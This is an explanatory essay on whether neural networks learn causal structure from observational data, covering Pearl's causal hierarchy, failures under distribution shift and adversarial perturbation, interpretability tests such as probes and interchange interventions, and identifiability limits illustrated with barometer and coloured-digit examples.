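# Do neural networks learn causal structure from observational data? What their failures under perturbation and adversarial attack show

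## Prediction, intervention and perturbation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Neural networks can label photographs, forecast weather and write text. Most of their training data are observational, meaning that the variables were recorded without anyone setting their values. Networks learn from such data which variables are correlated. Researchers disagree about whether they also learn anything about the data-generating process (the real or simulated process that produced the data, including its hidden variables and noise), and in particular whether they learn what causes what.

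Much of the dispute concerns how networks fail. A classifier that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly can fail when the image is slightly blurred, when the object appears against an unusual background, or when the pixels are changed too slightly for a person to notice. Some researchers take these failures as a sign that the network learned correlations but not the causes behind them. Judging that inference requires some terms from statistics and the theory of causation.

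### What training does

Supervised learning, the simplest case, uses pairs of an input X, such as the pixels of an image, and a label Y, such as "dog". The usual assumption is that the pairs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning each is drawn independently from one fixed joint distribution P(X, Y). A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the label, and training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss over the sample. If the loss is squared error, the mean of Y given X minimizes the expected loss, so a well-trained network approaches that mean. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that, for i.i.d. data, statistical theory guarantees that suitable learning algorithms converge on the lowest achievable loss as the sample grows.

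The guarantee covers new samples from the same distribution. In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf call success on such samples "weak generalization" and success on inputs outside the training distribution's range "strong generalization".

The guarantee does not cover interventions. Countries with more storks have more human births, so a good predictor of the birth rate might use the number of storks. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a politician who asks whether breeding storks would raise the birth rate. The predictor's accuracy has no bearing on the answer. Land area probably explains the correlation, since large countries have more of both.

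### Structural causal models

To state the politician's question exactly, one needs more than a joint distribution. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by its own function from its direct causes and a noise term:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ (its "parents"), Uᵢ for whatever else influences it, and fᵢ for its mechanism. The sign := marks an assignment, as in a programming language. The right-hand side produces the left, so the assignment can't be rearranged like an equation. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph, which normally has no loops. The graph shows which variables depend on which but not how, so it contains less information than the assignments.

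Once the noise terms have a distribution, drawing a value for each and then computing the variables in the order of the arrows generates one data point. Repeating this many times gives a sample from the joint distribution, and an observational dataset contains only such a sample. If two noise terms depend on each other, the model is missing a common cause, called a confounder, like the land area that links storks and babies.

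The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. With the gas connected, the knob (0 to 3) sets the gas level. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and the meat cooks according to the flame. With the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Somebody could, for example, pour in kerosene and light a low flame by hand. In the model, this means replacing the assignment for the flame with Flame := 1 and leaving every other assignment alone, which is standardly written do(Flame = 1). The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because changes pass from causes to effects and not back. Someone who sees a low flame on a working grill can conclude that the knob is low, unless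 they set the flame by hand.

### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, calls them association, intervention and counterfactuals:

- Association, written P(y | x), concerns what seeing X indicates about Y. What does a symptom reveal about a disease?
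- Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), concerns what happens to Y if someone sets X. Will my headache go away if I take aspirin?
- A counterfactual, written P(y_x | x′, y′), concerns what Y would have been had X been x, when in fact X was x′ and Y was y′. Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

Anyone who can answer questions at one level of Pearl's hierarchy can also answer questions at the levels below it. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that the reverse is false for almost all structural causal models. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) extended this result to models built from neural networks.

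Counterfactuals, the third level, are easy to confuse with interventions, the second. A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened, and computing it takes three steps: use what happened to update the noise terms, replace the assignment of the variable in question, then recompute. Even perfect experimental data may not determine the answer. Suppose that 11 percent of people who work with asbestos get lung cancer, against 6 percent of similar people who do not, and that asbestos accounts for the whole difference. Ted worked with asbestos and has lung cancer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probability that he would have avoided it without the asbestos could be anywhere from about 45 percent to 100 percent, because these figures do not show how many of the sick workers would have fallen ill anyway.

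Pearl puts machine learning, including deep learning, on the first level. He argues that interventional facts cannot come from passive observation "regardless of how big the data", and that a better loss function doesn't help if it still measures only a property of the observed data. This placement is still common. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts supervised and unsupervised learning on the first level and the multi-armed bandit, a learner that tries out actions and records their results, on the second. This classifies learners by the kind of data they receive. Most of the disagreement is about a separate question, which is what a trained network ends up representing.

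### Two models, one distribution

*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) describes, in general form, a pair of models that illustrates the gap between the levels. The numbers here are one instance of that general form.

In model A, X causes Y. X is standard normal (mean 0, variance 1), and Y := 0.8X + noise, where the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.36 and is independent of X. In model B, Y causes X. Y is standard normal, and X := 0.8Y + noise, where the noise has the same distribution as in model A and is independent of Y.

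In A, the variance of Y is 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.8. In B, the same calculation with X and Y swapped gives X a variance of 1 and the same covariance. Means, variances and covariance fully determine a joint normal distribution, so A and B produce the same one, and no sample, however large, favours either. In both cases, a network that learns to predict Y from X approaches the function 0.8x. For cases with X = 2 it predicts 1.6, which is the correct average of Y in those cases.

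If we intervene to set X to 2, the mechanism for Y still operates in A, so Y has mean 1.6. In B, the intervention deletes the only assignment connecting X and Y, so Y keeps its original distribution, with mean 0.

The models also give different results for what would have happened in a single case. If X was 2 and Y was 2.2, the noise in A must have been 2.2 − 1.6 = 0.6, so Y would have been 0.6 had X been 0. In B, Y would still have been 2.2.

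| Question | Model A (X causes Y) | Model B (Y causes X) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of Y among cases with X = 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Mean of Y under do(X = 2) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Y had X been 0, in a case with X = 2 and Y = 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

Using the network to forecast the result of the intervention gives the right answer in A and an error of 1.6 in B. Inspecting the network would not reveal which situation it is in, since the two training runs could produce identical parameters. A hidden common cause can also produce the same joint distribution. Let Z be standard normal, and let X and Y each equal √0.8 × Z plus their own independent noise of variance 0.2. In this case, setting X has no effect on Y.

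The example is unfavourable because the tie depends on linear relationships and normally distributed noise. Mooij and colleagues review results showing that other combinations of relationships and noise often leave evidence of the causal direction in the joint distribution.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Predicting Y from X is causal prediction in model A, where X causes Y, and anticausal prediction in model B, where Y causes X. Both can be equally accurate on the training distribution. Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) argue that the two should behave differently when the population changes. Their key assumption is that the mechanism turning cause into effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs, so one may change while the other stays the same.

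If the mean of the cause moves from 0 to 1 and the mechanism stays the same, the best prediction of Y from X changes in only one of the two models. In A, where X is the cause, it remains 0.8x, but in B, where Y is the cause, it becomes 0.8x + 0.36. The old network's predictions in B are now too low by 0.36 at every input, because its rule depended on the cause's old distribution. The change in A is an example of covariate shift, and the change in B is an example of prior probability shift. Even in the causal direction, a network fitted to finite data may track the mechanism well only where training inputs were plentiful.

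Image classification is the usual example of anticausal prediction. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention moves the hand, which produces the image, so the pixels are an effect of the label. Kilbertus and colleagues hold that much of machine learning has this form, including recognising objects from pictures and sentiments from behaviour.

But the direction depends on how the dataset was made. In their 2021 survey, Schölkopf and colleagues describe three ways to produce the same collection of digits. If an experimenter gives a writer labels and asks for matching images, the label causes the image and the task is anticausal. If the writer chooses the digits herself and records each label beside the image, both are effects of her intention. If someone names finished images, the image causes the label. Whether image classification is anticausal therefore also depends on what the label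 Y means. When annotators label photographs afterwards, the image causes Y if Y is the recorded label, but Y causes the image if Y is the animal that stood in front of the camera.

### Corruption, shift and attack

The failures at issue follow three different kinds of change.

Random corruptions, such as camera blur, sensor noise, heavy compression and changes in brightness, degrade an input in ways that do not depend on the network, so they do not target its weaknesses. Researchers build test sets by applying these corruptions to ordinary images at fixed strengths, which leaves the correct labels unchanged.

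Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the data a model is later given. A test set full of blurred images is one example, but the cases that matter most for causality come from a change in how the data arise. An object may appear in surroundings where it was rarely seen during training. Schölkopf and colleagues also cite a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, whose accuracy depended on socio-economic conditions in the Thai clinics that used it. In terms of structural causal models, at least one mechanism or noise distribution has changed, and knowing which one helps a great deal.

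An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed size limit, so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker starts from an image x with label y and looks for the change δ that maximizes the loss at x + δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Under one common measure of size, no pixel may change by more than ε. A small ε is meant to keep the correct label the same, though Schölkopf and colleagues call such limits a crude approximation to what people tolerate. Unlike blur, δ is found by a search that targets one particular model. A network can therefore withstand random noise of a given size but fail on a worst-case change of the same size or smaller.

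People connect these failures with causality because mechanisms should survive changes that correlations do not. For example, altitude affects temperature. The distribution of altitudes among weather stations differs between Austria and Switzerland, but the expected temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both. A model that had captured this mechanism in one country could therefore be used in the other, while one that predicted altitude from temperature would need correcting. This makes it easy to read a network's failure under new conditions as evidence that it never learned the mechanism. Pearl goes further, claiming that robustness to changed conditions "requires a causal model of the environment". Adversarial examples seem to fit the same pattern. Editing the pixels of a finished photograph is an intervention on the image that leaves the photographed animal unchanged,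 yet the network's answer changes, perhaps because it relies on non-robust features, whose link to the label a small change can reverse. Schölkopf and colleagues are more careful than Pearl. They observe that attacked images violate the i.i.d. assumption, so the guarantees of purely statistical learning do not cover them, and they suggest only as a hypothesis that causal direction influences adversarial vulnerability.

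## What it would mean for a network to have learned causal structure

Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's needle and makes a storm more likely, but the needle has no effect on the weather. Suppose pressure is low on 30 percent of days, storms follow on 80 percent of low-pressure days and 10 percent of other days, and the needle always shows the pressure correctly. A well-trained network that predicts storms from the needle will output a storm probability of 0.8 when the needle is low and 0.1 when it is high, and no forecast from the needle alone can do better.

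Whether this network has learned causal structure depends on what the phrase means. Researchers use it for at least five claims, each with its own test:

1. The network predicts interventions correctly. For every intervention on a stated list, its prediction matches what the intervention really brings about. The test is to carry out the interventions and compare.
2. The latent factors (the unobserved variables behind the data, here the pressure) are decodable. A simple function of the network's activations, the numbers its units compute for a given input, recovers each factor. The test is to fit such a function on some inputs and measure its accuracy on others.
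3. The network uses the factors. Overwriting a factor's value inside the network changes the output as setting that factor would change the outcome in the true process. The test is to overwrite it and compare.
4. The network represents the relations among the factors. Overwriting one factor inside it changes the factors that depend on that one in the true process, by the right amount, and leaves the others alone. The test is a series of such edits, including some that should have no effect.
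5. The network falls back on the factors when it learns a new task from a few examples. Its new answers agree for inputs that share the same factor values and tend to differ for inputs that do not. The test is to train it briefly on many small invented tasks and look at how it extends each one to new inputs.

### Forcing the needle

Suppose someone holds the needle at "low" with a finger every day. This does not change the air pressure, so storms still come on 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31 percent of days. The network outputs 0.8 every day, so claim 1 is false for this intervention. If someone lowered the air pressure instead, the needle would drop, storms would follow 80 percent of the time, and the network's 0.8 would be right. Claim 1 is therefore incomplete without a list of the interventions it covers.

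More data of the same sort would not help. The network receives the same input whether the weather or a finger moved the barometer's needle, so it has to give the same output. To do better, it would need another input showing whether a finger had moved the needle, and data or assumptions that justify ignoring the needle when one had.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, produced the same situation with images, using ink hue in place of the needle. They trained standard image networks on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels on 26 percent of the edits, the same rate at which hue-based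 labels differed from shape-based ones.

The list of interventions also has to describe physical actions, or claim 1 becomes impossible to refute. Suppose someone believes that needles cause storms, and so expects storms on 80 percent of the days when the finger holds the needle low. Storms come on 31 percent. The believer replies that the finger must have disturbed the weather too, so nobody has yet performed the intervention "set the needle and nothing else". Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) analyse this kind of reply in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* They prove that if an action counts as the intended intervention only when it has the effects the model assigns to that intervention, then every causal model that fits the observational data passes every experiment. To avoid this, the experimenter should decide which actions count as which interventions before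 counting storms. For example, pumping air out of a jar around the barometer also lowers the needle, and this could count as setting either the needle or the pressure.

### The network's own causal structure

The finger acts on the world. The edits in claims 3 and 4 act on the network, which has a causal structure of its own. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as a structural causal model:

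H₁ := f₁(X), H₂ := f₂(H₁), Y := f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. Each layer's function is a mechanism, and there is no noise, so an input and an intervention together determine every activation and the output. The intervention do(H₂ = h) means overwriting the second layer's activations with h and running the rest of the network.

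Finding causes in a neural network is easy compared with finding them in the weather. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) remark in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers in a sense already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, and they can measure and change any unit exactly. But they lack a description of those facts that is short enough to understand.

The causal structure inside a network need not resemble the causal structure of the world. In the world, pressure causes both the needle's position and the storm. In the network, the needle's reading causes a hidden activation, which causes the forecast, so the needle is a cause of the forecast but not of the storm. Every network that forecasts from a needle computes in this order, so the order is not evidence that the network has learned the wrong causes of storms. Similarly, a network that classifies animals from photographs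 computes the label from the pixels, even though the animal caused the pixels.

### Reading a factor out

The usual test of claim 2 is a linear probe. A researcher freezes the network, records its activations h on many inputs, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the factor as closely as possible. If w·h + b also predicts the factor well on new inputs, the factor is linearly decodable.

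If the barometer network has a hidden unit that copies the needle, a probe on that unit recovers the pressure perfectly. Once the finger holds the needle at "low", the same probe gives "low" every day and is right on only 30 percent of days. Decodability thus depends on the distribution of inputs as well as the network. In this case it also shows little about the network, since a probe fitted directly to the needle's reading would do just as well.

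Even when a probe finds a value that the network had to compute, the network may not use that value to produce its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small network that receives three digits i, j and k and outputs their sum. Its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output copies the second. A probe reads i + j perfectly from the first unit, yet overwriting that unit with any number leaves the output unchanged.

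A subtler version of this can arise in larger networks. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss a language model's refusals of harmful requests. Suppose a probe on one layer accurately predicts whether the model will refuse. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that drives both the probed activations and the refusal. The probed activations would then predict the refusal without causing it, as a barometer predicts a storm. In their view, an accurate probe shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. They place probes on the associational level of Pearl's hierarchy and edits on the interventional level.

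### Editing a factor, and causal abstraction

Testing claim 3 requires editing the network's activations, and the standard edit is an interchange intervention. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues explains it with another network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that this network first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. The experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the activations at that location, then runs it on (1, 2, 3) with the saved activations substituted there. If the hypothesis is right, the output is (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that the location plays no part, and an output of 15 would suggest that it already holds the whole sum.

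Causal abstraction is a theory for drawing conclusions about the network from many such swaps. It relates the network, treated as a low-level causal model, to a high-level model with a few meaningful variables, such as one that first adds x and y, then adds z. An alignment assigns each high-level variable its own group of units, with a rule that translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. Some units may be left unassigned. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if intervening in the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating first and then making the matching intervention in the high-level model. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, call the mismatch between the two results the abstraction error. For real networks, researchers usually report interchange-intervention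 accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction.

Many variables are spread over units that also serve other purposes, so no group of whole units matches them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) handles this with *distributed alignment search*, which learns a new set of axes for a layer's activations and swaps values along them. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to use swaps as a training signal, so that a network's internal structure comes to implement a chosen causal model.

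Probes and swaps can give different results for the same network. Geiger and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a language model, to judge how two sentences relate logically. The labels came from a known algorithm with a tree-shaped causal structure, so the researchers could compare the network with the true process. BERT reached 88 percent accuracy, against 46 percent for a simpler recurrent network. Probes detected the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps showed that this relation affected the answer at only a few locations. BERT matched the algorithm only on subsets of the examples, though these were much larger than the recurrent network's.

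In the barometer network, the experimenter copies the hidden unit's value from a low-pressure day into a run on a high-pressure day, and the forecast rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Setting the pressure to low would have raised the chance of a storm by the same amount, so the network passes the test of claim 3 while failing claim 1 for the needle. But it passes only if the unit is labeled "pressure". If the unit is labeled "needle", the swap gives the wrong result, because moving a real needle on a high-pressure day leaves the chance of a storm at 10 percent. Swaps between ordinary days can't show which label is right, because needle and pressure always agree on those days. Forcing the needle to disagree with the pressure shows that the unit follows the needle. The network is using a stand-in for pressure that is reliable only while the barometer works. Felekis and colleagues treat this dependence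 as a general problem, because methods that learn abstractions usually assume that the noise distributions stay fixed, and a sticky needle would change one.

Claim 1 does not require claim 3 either. A lookup table compiled from experiments could correctly predict the result of every listed intervention without containing anything that corresponds to pressure.

Claim 4 requires at least two factors. Suppose the network also forecasts the reading of a second, equally accurate barometer across town. One possible network estimates the pressure and derives both forecasts from that estimate, which matches the true process. Another forecasts the second barometer's reading and derives the storm forecast from it, as if the reading caused the storm. The two networks give identical outputs on ordinary days, and a probe finds the pressure in both. Overwriting the forecast of the reading distinguishes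 them, because this changes the storm forecast only in the second network.

Such edits are weaker evidence of causal direction than they seem. An edit affects only later layers, so if overwriting A changes B but overwriting B doesn't change A, the reason may simply be that the network computes A earlier. And when a needle's reading is an input, the network has to compute pressure from the reading, even though pressure causes the reading. It can compute in the causal direction, from pressure to reading, only when it predicts the reading.

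### Learning something new

Claim 5 is about what a network does with a little new information. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with what they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike a linear probe, it uses the network's outputs, not its internal activations. They start from a proposed world model, which assigns every input to a state. In the simplest version, they give each state a random label, 0 or 1, train the network further on a few labelled inputs, and record its answers on other inputs. They repeat this with many random labellings and compute two scores. The first is how often two inputs in the same state receive the same answer, and the second is how often two inputs in different states receive different answers. Both are necessary because a network that always answers 0 gets a perfect first score.

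A version of the storm forecaster that works from photographs of barometers, some with dials and some with digital displays, could learn one rule for dials and an unrelated rule for displays and still forecast perfectly. A probe fitted to both kinds of photograph might recover the pressure, and the forecasts would stay correct if someone changed the pressure itself. Suppose the network is then trained on a few photographs of dials to predict whether water will boil at an unusually low temperature, which also depends on pressure. If it relies on pressure, it will extend the new rule to displays. If it has two unrelated rules, it may fail on displays, in which case claim 5 is false although claim 2 is true. The reverse can also happen, since the original network, with its single hidden unit, could pass this test using needle readings and still forecast wrongly when a finger moves the needle.

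Vafa and colleagues argue that linear probes cannot substitute for their test, because many sets of states may be decodable from the same activations and a probe does not show which one the network uses. Their model of planetary orbits predicted trajectories accurately but failed the test, and models trained on the board game Othello also did poorly on it.

### How far the tests can be trusted

Swaps are the main evidence for claims 3 and 4, so support for those claims depends largely on how easily a network can pass them by accident. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the alignment can be an arbitrarily complicated function, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. Researchers may then credit the network with computation that the alignment performs.

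Their experiments go beyond the theorem by testing networks that cannot do the task, which was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". With a flexible alignment, language models with random, untrained parameters reached 100 percent interchange-intervention accuracy, so a perfect score alone is very weak evidence of what a network has learned. The flexible alignments failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the sentences used to fit them. Linear alignments came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's ability to do the task. They therefore seem preferable, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the preference formally, and some networks may store information in non-linear form. A convincing result would use a restricted alignment,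 hold up on new kinds of input, and clearly beat the same procedure on an untrained network.

Edits can also mislead by putting a network into a state it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across a wide range of editing methods, and that such edits can activate hidden circuits whose output seems to confirm the hypothesis being tested. Suppose two units of the barometer network both copy the needle. Overwriting one makes them disagree, which no real input does, and a later unit that responds only to disagreements could then produce the expected forecast. The experimenter would attribute to the pressure variable an effect it never has in normal operation.

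A network may also route information around the unit under study. Khanzadeh and colleagues designed a procedure that picks edits for which the candidate explanations predict different results, then discards the explanations that the actual result contradicts. It stops when no permitted edit can separate the remaining explanations, and certifies that they correctly predict the result of every permitted edit. This guarantee holds only if the true explanation was among the candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that all the candidates relied on, certificates covering edits to that unit could be wrong without warning, and twenty random follow-up edits refuted 69 percent of them.

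Another gap comes from editing one place at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider two sites, A and B, where A feeds B through a linear connection. Let a and b be their values. Editing A lets B recompute, so the pair stays on the line b = ma + c. Editing B leaves A at its normal value a₀. Single edits therefore visit only two lines, and the term

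(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero on both. Anyone can add a multiple of it to an explanation without changing a single prediction about single edits, although predictions about changing A and B together will change. Among explanations that are polynomials of degree three or less, single edits miss 30 percent of the dimensions with two sites (3 of 10) and 71 percent with five (40 of 56).

Real networks may be less sensitive to upstream changes than this calculation suggests. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, Kadu and colleagues changed a component upstream of one that helps complete sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. In the median run, the downstream component's effect changed by only 2.62 percent of its typical size. They treat the result as exploratory, and it concerns one well-studied circuit.

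Sampling error adds to these problems. Asiaee notes that a typical evaluation tries a few thousand swaps and reports a single score, even though the score depends on which swaps the experimenter draws. For example, swapping each variable with probability 0.1 is a much milder test than swapping it with probability 0.5. By the simplest bound Asiaee uses, a score from 2,000 swaps is uncertain by about three percentage points either way at 95 percent confidence. Scores of 97 percent for one explanation and 95 percent for its rival would therefore not be enough to choose between them.

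## What observational data cannot settle

Observational data do not determine the answers to most questions about interventions, no matter how large the dataset is or what kind of network learns from it. The tests described so far examine trained networks, but this limit exists before training begins.

### The argument

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a drug that would lower survival from 40 percent if nobody took it to 25 percent if everyone did. Yet in the records, survival is 43 percentage points higher among patients who took it than among those who didn't. A quarter of patients have a hidden trait that changes how the drug affects them. With the drug, everyone with the trait survives and everyone else dies. Without it, 70 percent of people with the trait survive, and 30 percent of the others. The doctors were good at choosing patients who would benefit, so most of those treated had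 the trait.

In a second hospital, doctors could assign the drug at random, and the drug could cause a 43-point rise in survival. If the overall treatment and survival rates were the same as in the first hospital, the two hospitals' records of treatment and survival would have the same distribution. A network trained on either set would learn to predict survival equally well, but treating everyone would save lives in the second hospital and kill people in the first.

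The general argument has two premises:

1. Different causal models can produce the same observational distribution while disagreeing about an intervention.
2. Training uses only samples from that distribution.

Training therefore gives the same result (or, if it involves chance, the same spread of results) whichever model produced the data. Since the models disagree about the intervention, a single answer must be wrong for at least one of them. Adding data or enlarging the network only brings it closer to the distribution that the models share. Thomas (2025) argues in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* that a formula that computed interventional answers from the observational distribution alone would have to output two different numbers for the same input.

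What is missing is called identifiability, and it always depends on what we assume. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) defines a causal quantity as identifiable within a class of data-generating processes if all processes in the class that share an observational distribution give the quantity the same value. The drug's effect is not identifiable if the class contains both hospitals, but it becomes identifiable if we know that the doctors assigned the drug at random.

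### How common the problem is

For almost every structural causal model, another model over the same observed variables has the same observational distribution but gives different results under some intervention. This follows from the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved. The interventional level of Pearl's hierarchy "collapses" to the observational level for a given true model if every model that matches its observational distribution also matches it on every intervention. One could then work out every causal effect from the observational distribution alone. The theorem states that the models for which any level collapses to a lower one have measure zero among all structural causal models. Infinitely many such models may still exist, just as a line in a square contains infinitely many points even though a point chosen at random from the square has probability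 zero of landing on it.

In some systems, experiments do settle every counterfactual. Suppose a fair coin flip sets X, and Y := X. Experiments are enough here because Y always takes whatever value X has. But observational data alone don't determine what the experiments would show, because X and Y would also always be equal if Y caused X.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved a version of the theorem that defines smallness using topology instead of measure. Their version holds even if we know the time order of all the variables. Time order would rule out a storm causing an earlier barometer reading, but not a hidden cause of both. Ibeling and Icard also connect the result to statistical testing, showing that data could not verify collapse even if we knew the time order.

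The theorem has two limits. First, it concerns the space of all mathematically possible models, and the mechanisms found in nature may occupy only a small part of that space. Second, a failure to collapse means that some interventional question is open, but the data may still be enough to answer others or to narrow the range of possible answers. For example, if 20 percent of all patients took the drug and survived, then at least 20 percent would survive if everyone took it, because those patients' treatment would not change.

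### Expressiveness and learnability

Neural networks are universal approximators, which means that a large enough network can come as close as one likes to any continuous function. This doesn't mean that a large enough network can learn any causal model from the data that model generates. Xia and colleagues show that this limit holds even for a model with a separate part for each causal mechanism. An ordinary classifier has no such parts, so it isn't clear how to perform an intervention in it. Their neural causal model is a structural causal model in which a separate network computes each variable from its direct causes and from noise that is uniform between 0 and 1.

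"The Causal-Neural Connection" proves that for every structural causal model whose variables take finitely many values, some neural causal model matches it on all observations, interventions and counterfactuals. But the causal hierarchy theorem still holds, so for almost every true model, some neural causal models fit the observational distribution perfectly but give wrong answers about interventions.

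The first result is about expressiveness, or whether correct parameters exist, and the second is about learnability, or whether the data determine them. Extra capacity helps with expressiveness but can make learning the correct parameters harder. For example, a straight line can pass through any single point, but one point doesn't determine the line's slope, and allowing curves adds more ways to fit the point.

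What narrows the choice is an assumption about causal structure. A linear example from Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI*, shows how much can depend on one arrow. In their model, C is a common cause of Z and Y, and Z also affects Y:

C := noise, Z := C + 0.1 × noise, Y := 2Z − 3C + 0.1 × noise

All three noise terms are independent and standard normal. Because C raises Z and lowers Y, Z and Y are negatively associated, and the best linear prediction of Y from Z alone has slope −0.97. But intervening to raise Z by 1 does not change C, and it raises Y by 2.

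Someone who measures C and knows that it is a common cause can recover the 2 from observational data by comparing cases with equal C. Without that knowledge, measuring C is not enough, because a second model, in which Z causes C and the equation for Y stays the same, can produce the same joint distribution of all three variables. In the second model, raising Z by 1 also raises C by 0.99, and Y falls by 0.97. So even with complete records of all three variables, an analyst could not tell from the data alone whether raising Z would raise or lower Y.

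Neural methods for testing identifiability look for this kind of disagreement. As *Computational Identifiability* (2026) describes them, they search among neural causal models for one that maximizes the causal quantity and one that minimizes it. Xia and colleagues require both models to fit the data and to respect a causal graph that the researcher supplies. If the two values agree, the quantity is identifiable. In the linear example, a search that allowed either arrow between C and Z would find the values 2 and −0.97, and possibly others. With the arrow fixed from C to Z and no hidden causes, the maximum and minimum would both be 2.

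### The coloured digits

Khanzadeh and colleagues turn the argument into a lower bound on error. Let V be the set of candidate causal models that fit the data S perfectly, and let L(S) be the candidate that a learner L chooses. Let R(P, P′) be the share of permitted interventions on which candidates P and P′ predict different results. Then, writing P* for the true model and E for the average over any randomness in the learner,

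sup over P* in V of E[R(L(S), P*)] ≥ ½ × max over P, P′ in V of R(P, P′)

For at least one model that fits the data, if that model is true, the learner's expected error rate on interventions is at least half the largest rate at which two such models disagree. The learner receives the same data whether P or P′ is true, so it makes the same predictions. Wherever P and P′ predict different results, the learner's prediction is wrong under at least one of them. Its two error rates therefore sum to at least R(P, P′), the rate at which P and P′ disagree, and the larger is at least half of that.

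The sample size affects the right-hand side only through which combinations of variables have occurred. If some combinations never occur, and the models disagree about interventions that produce them, the bound stays above zero however large the sample grows.

Their experiment with three coloured digits is an example. Each image shows a pointer digit, a left digit and a right digit, and a digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. A small pointer selects the left digit, a large pointer selects the right one, and the label records whether the selected digit is large. With a 7 as pointer and a 9 on the right, the label is 1. The ink ranges from green to red. In the training images, large digits are always close to red and small digits close to green, so a rule based on hue gives the same labels as one based on shape.

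Standard image networks trained on 60,000 such images labelled held-out images perfectly. But when a single digit was recoloured or swapped for one of the other size, they disagreed with the shape rule 26 percent of the time, as often as the hue rule does. Networks trained on 300 images instead of 60,000 had the same two results. Khanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned the hue rule. The bound implies that any learner would be wrong on at least 13 percent of these edits under one of the two rules.

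If hue had determined the labels, the training images would have been the same and these networks would have been right. It is therefore too strong to say that they made a mistake about their data.

A second version of the experiment used pure red and pure green ink and varied how often the colour matched the digit's size. Each digit went through its own small network ending in a single on/off unit, so the researchers could check which cue each unit responded to.

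| Digits with matching ink in training | Cue the networks used | Accuracy on held-out images with matching ink | Interventions of up to two changes on which the shape rule mispredicts the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | colour | 100.0% | 52% |
| 99% | shape, in 84% of cases | 99.7% | 6% |
| 90% or 50% | shape, in 98% of cases | 98.6% | 1% |

Giving one digit in a hundred the "wrong" colour was enough to make most of the networks use shape instead of colour. Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal this change. The networks that used colour scored highest because, on images with matching ink, colour is never misleading and is easier to recognise than handwriting.

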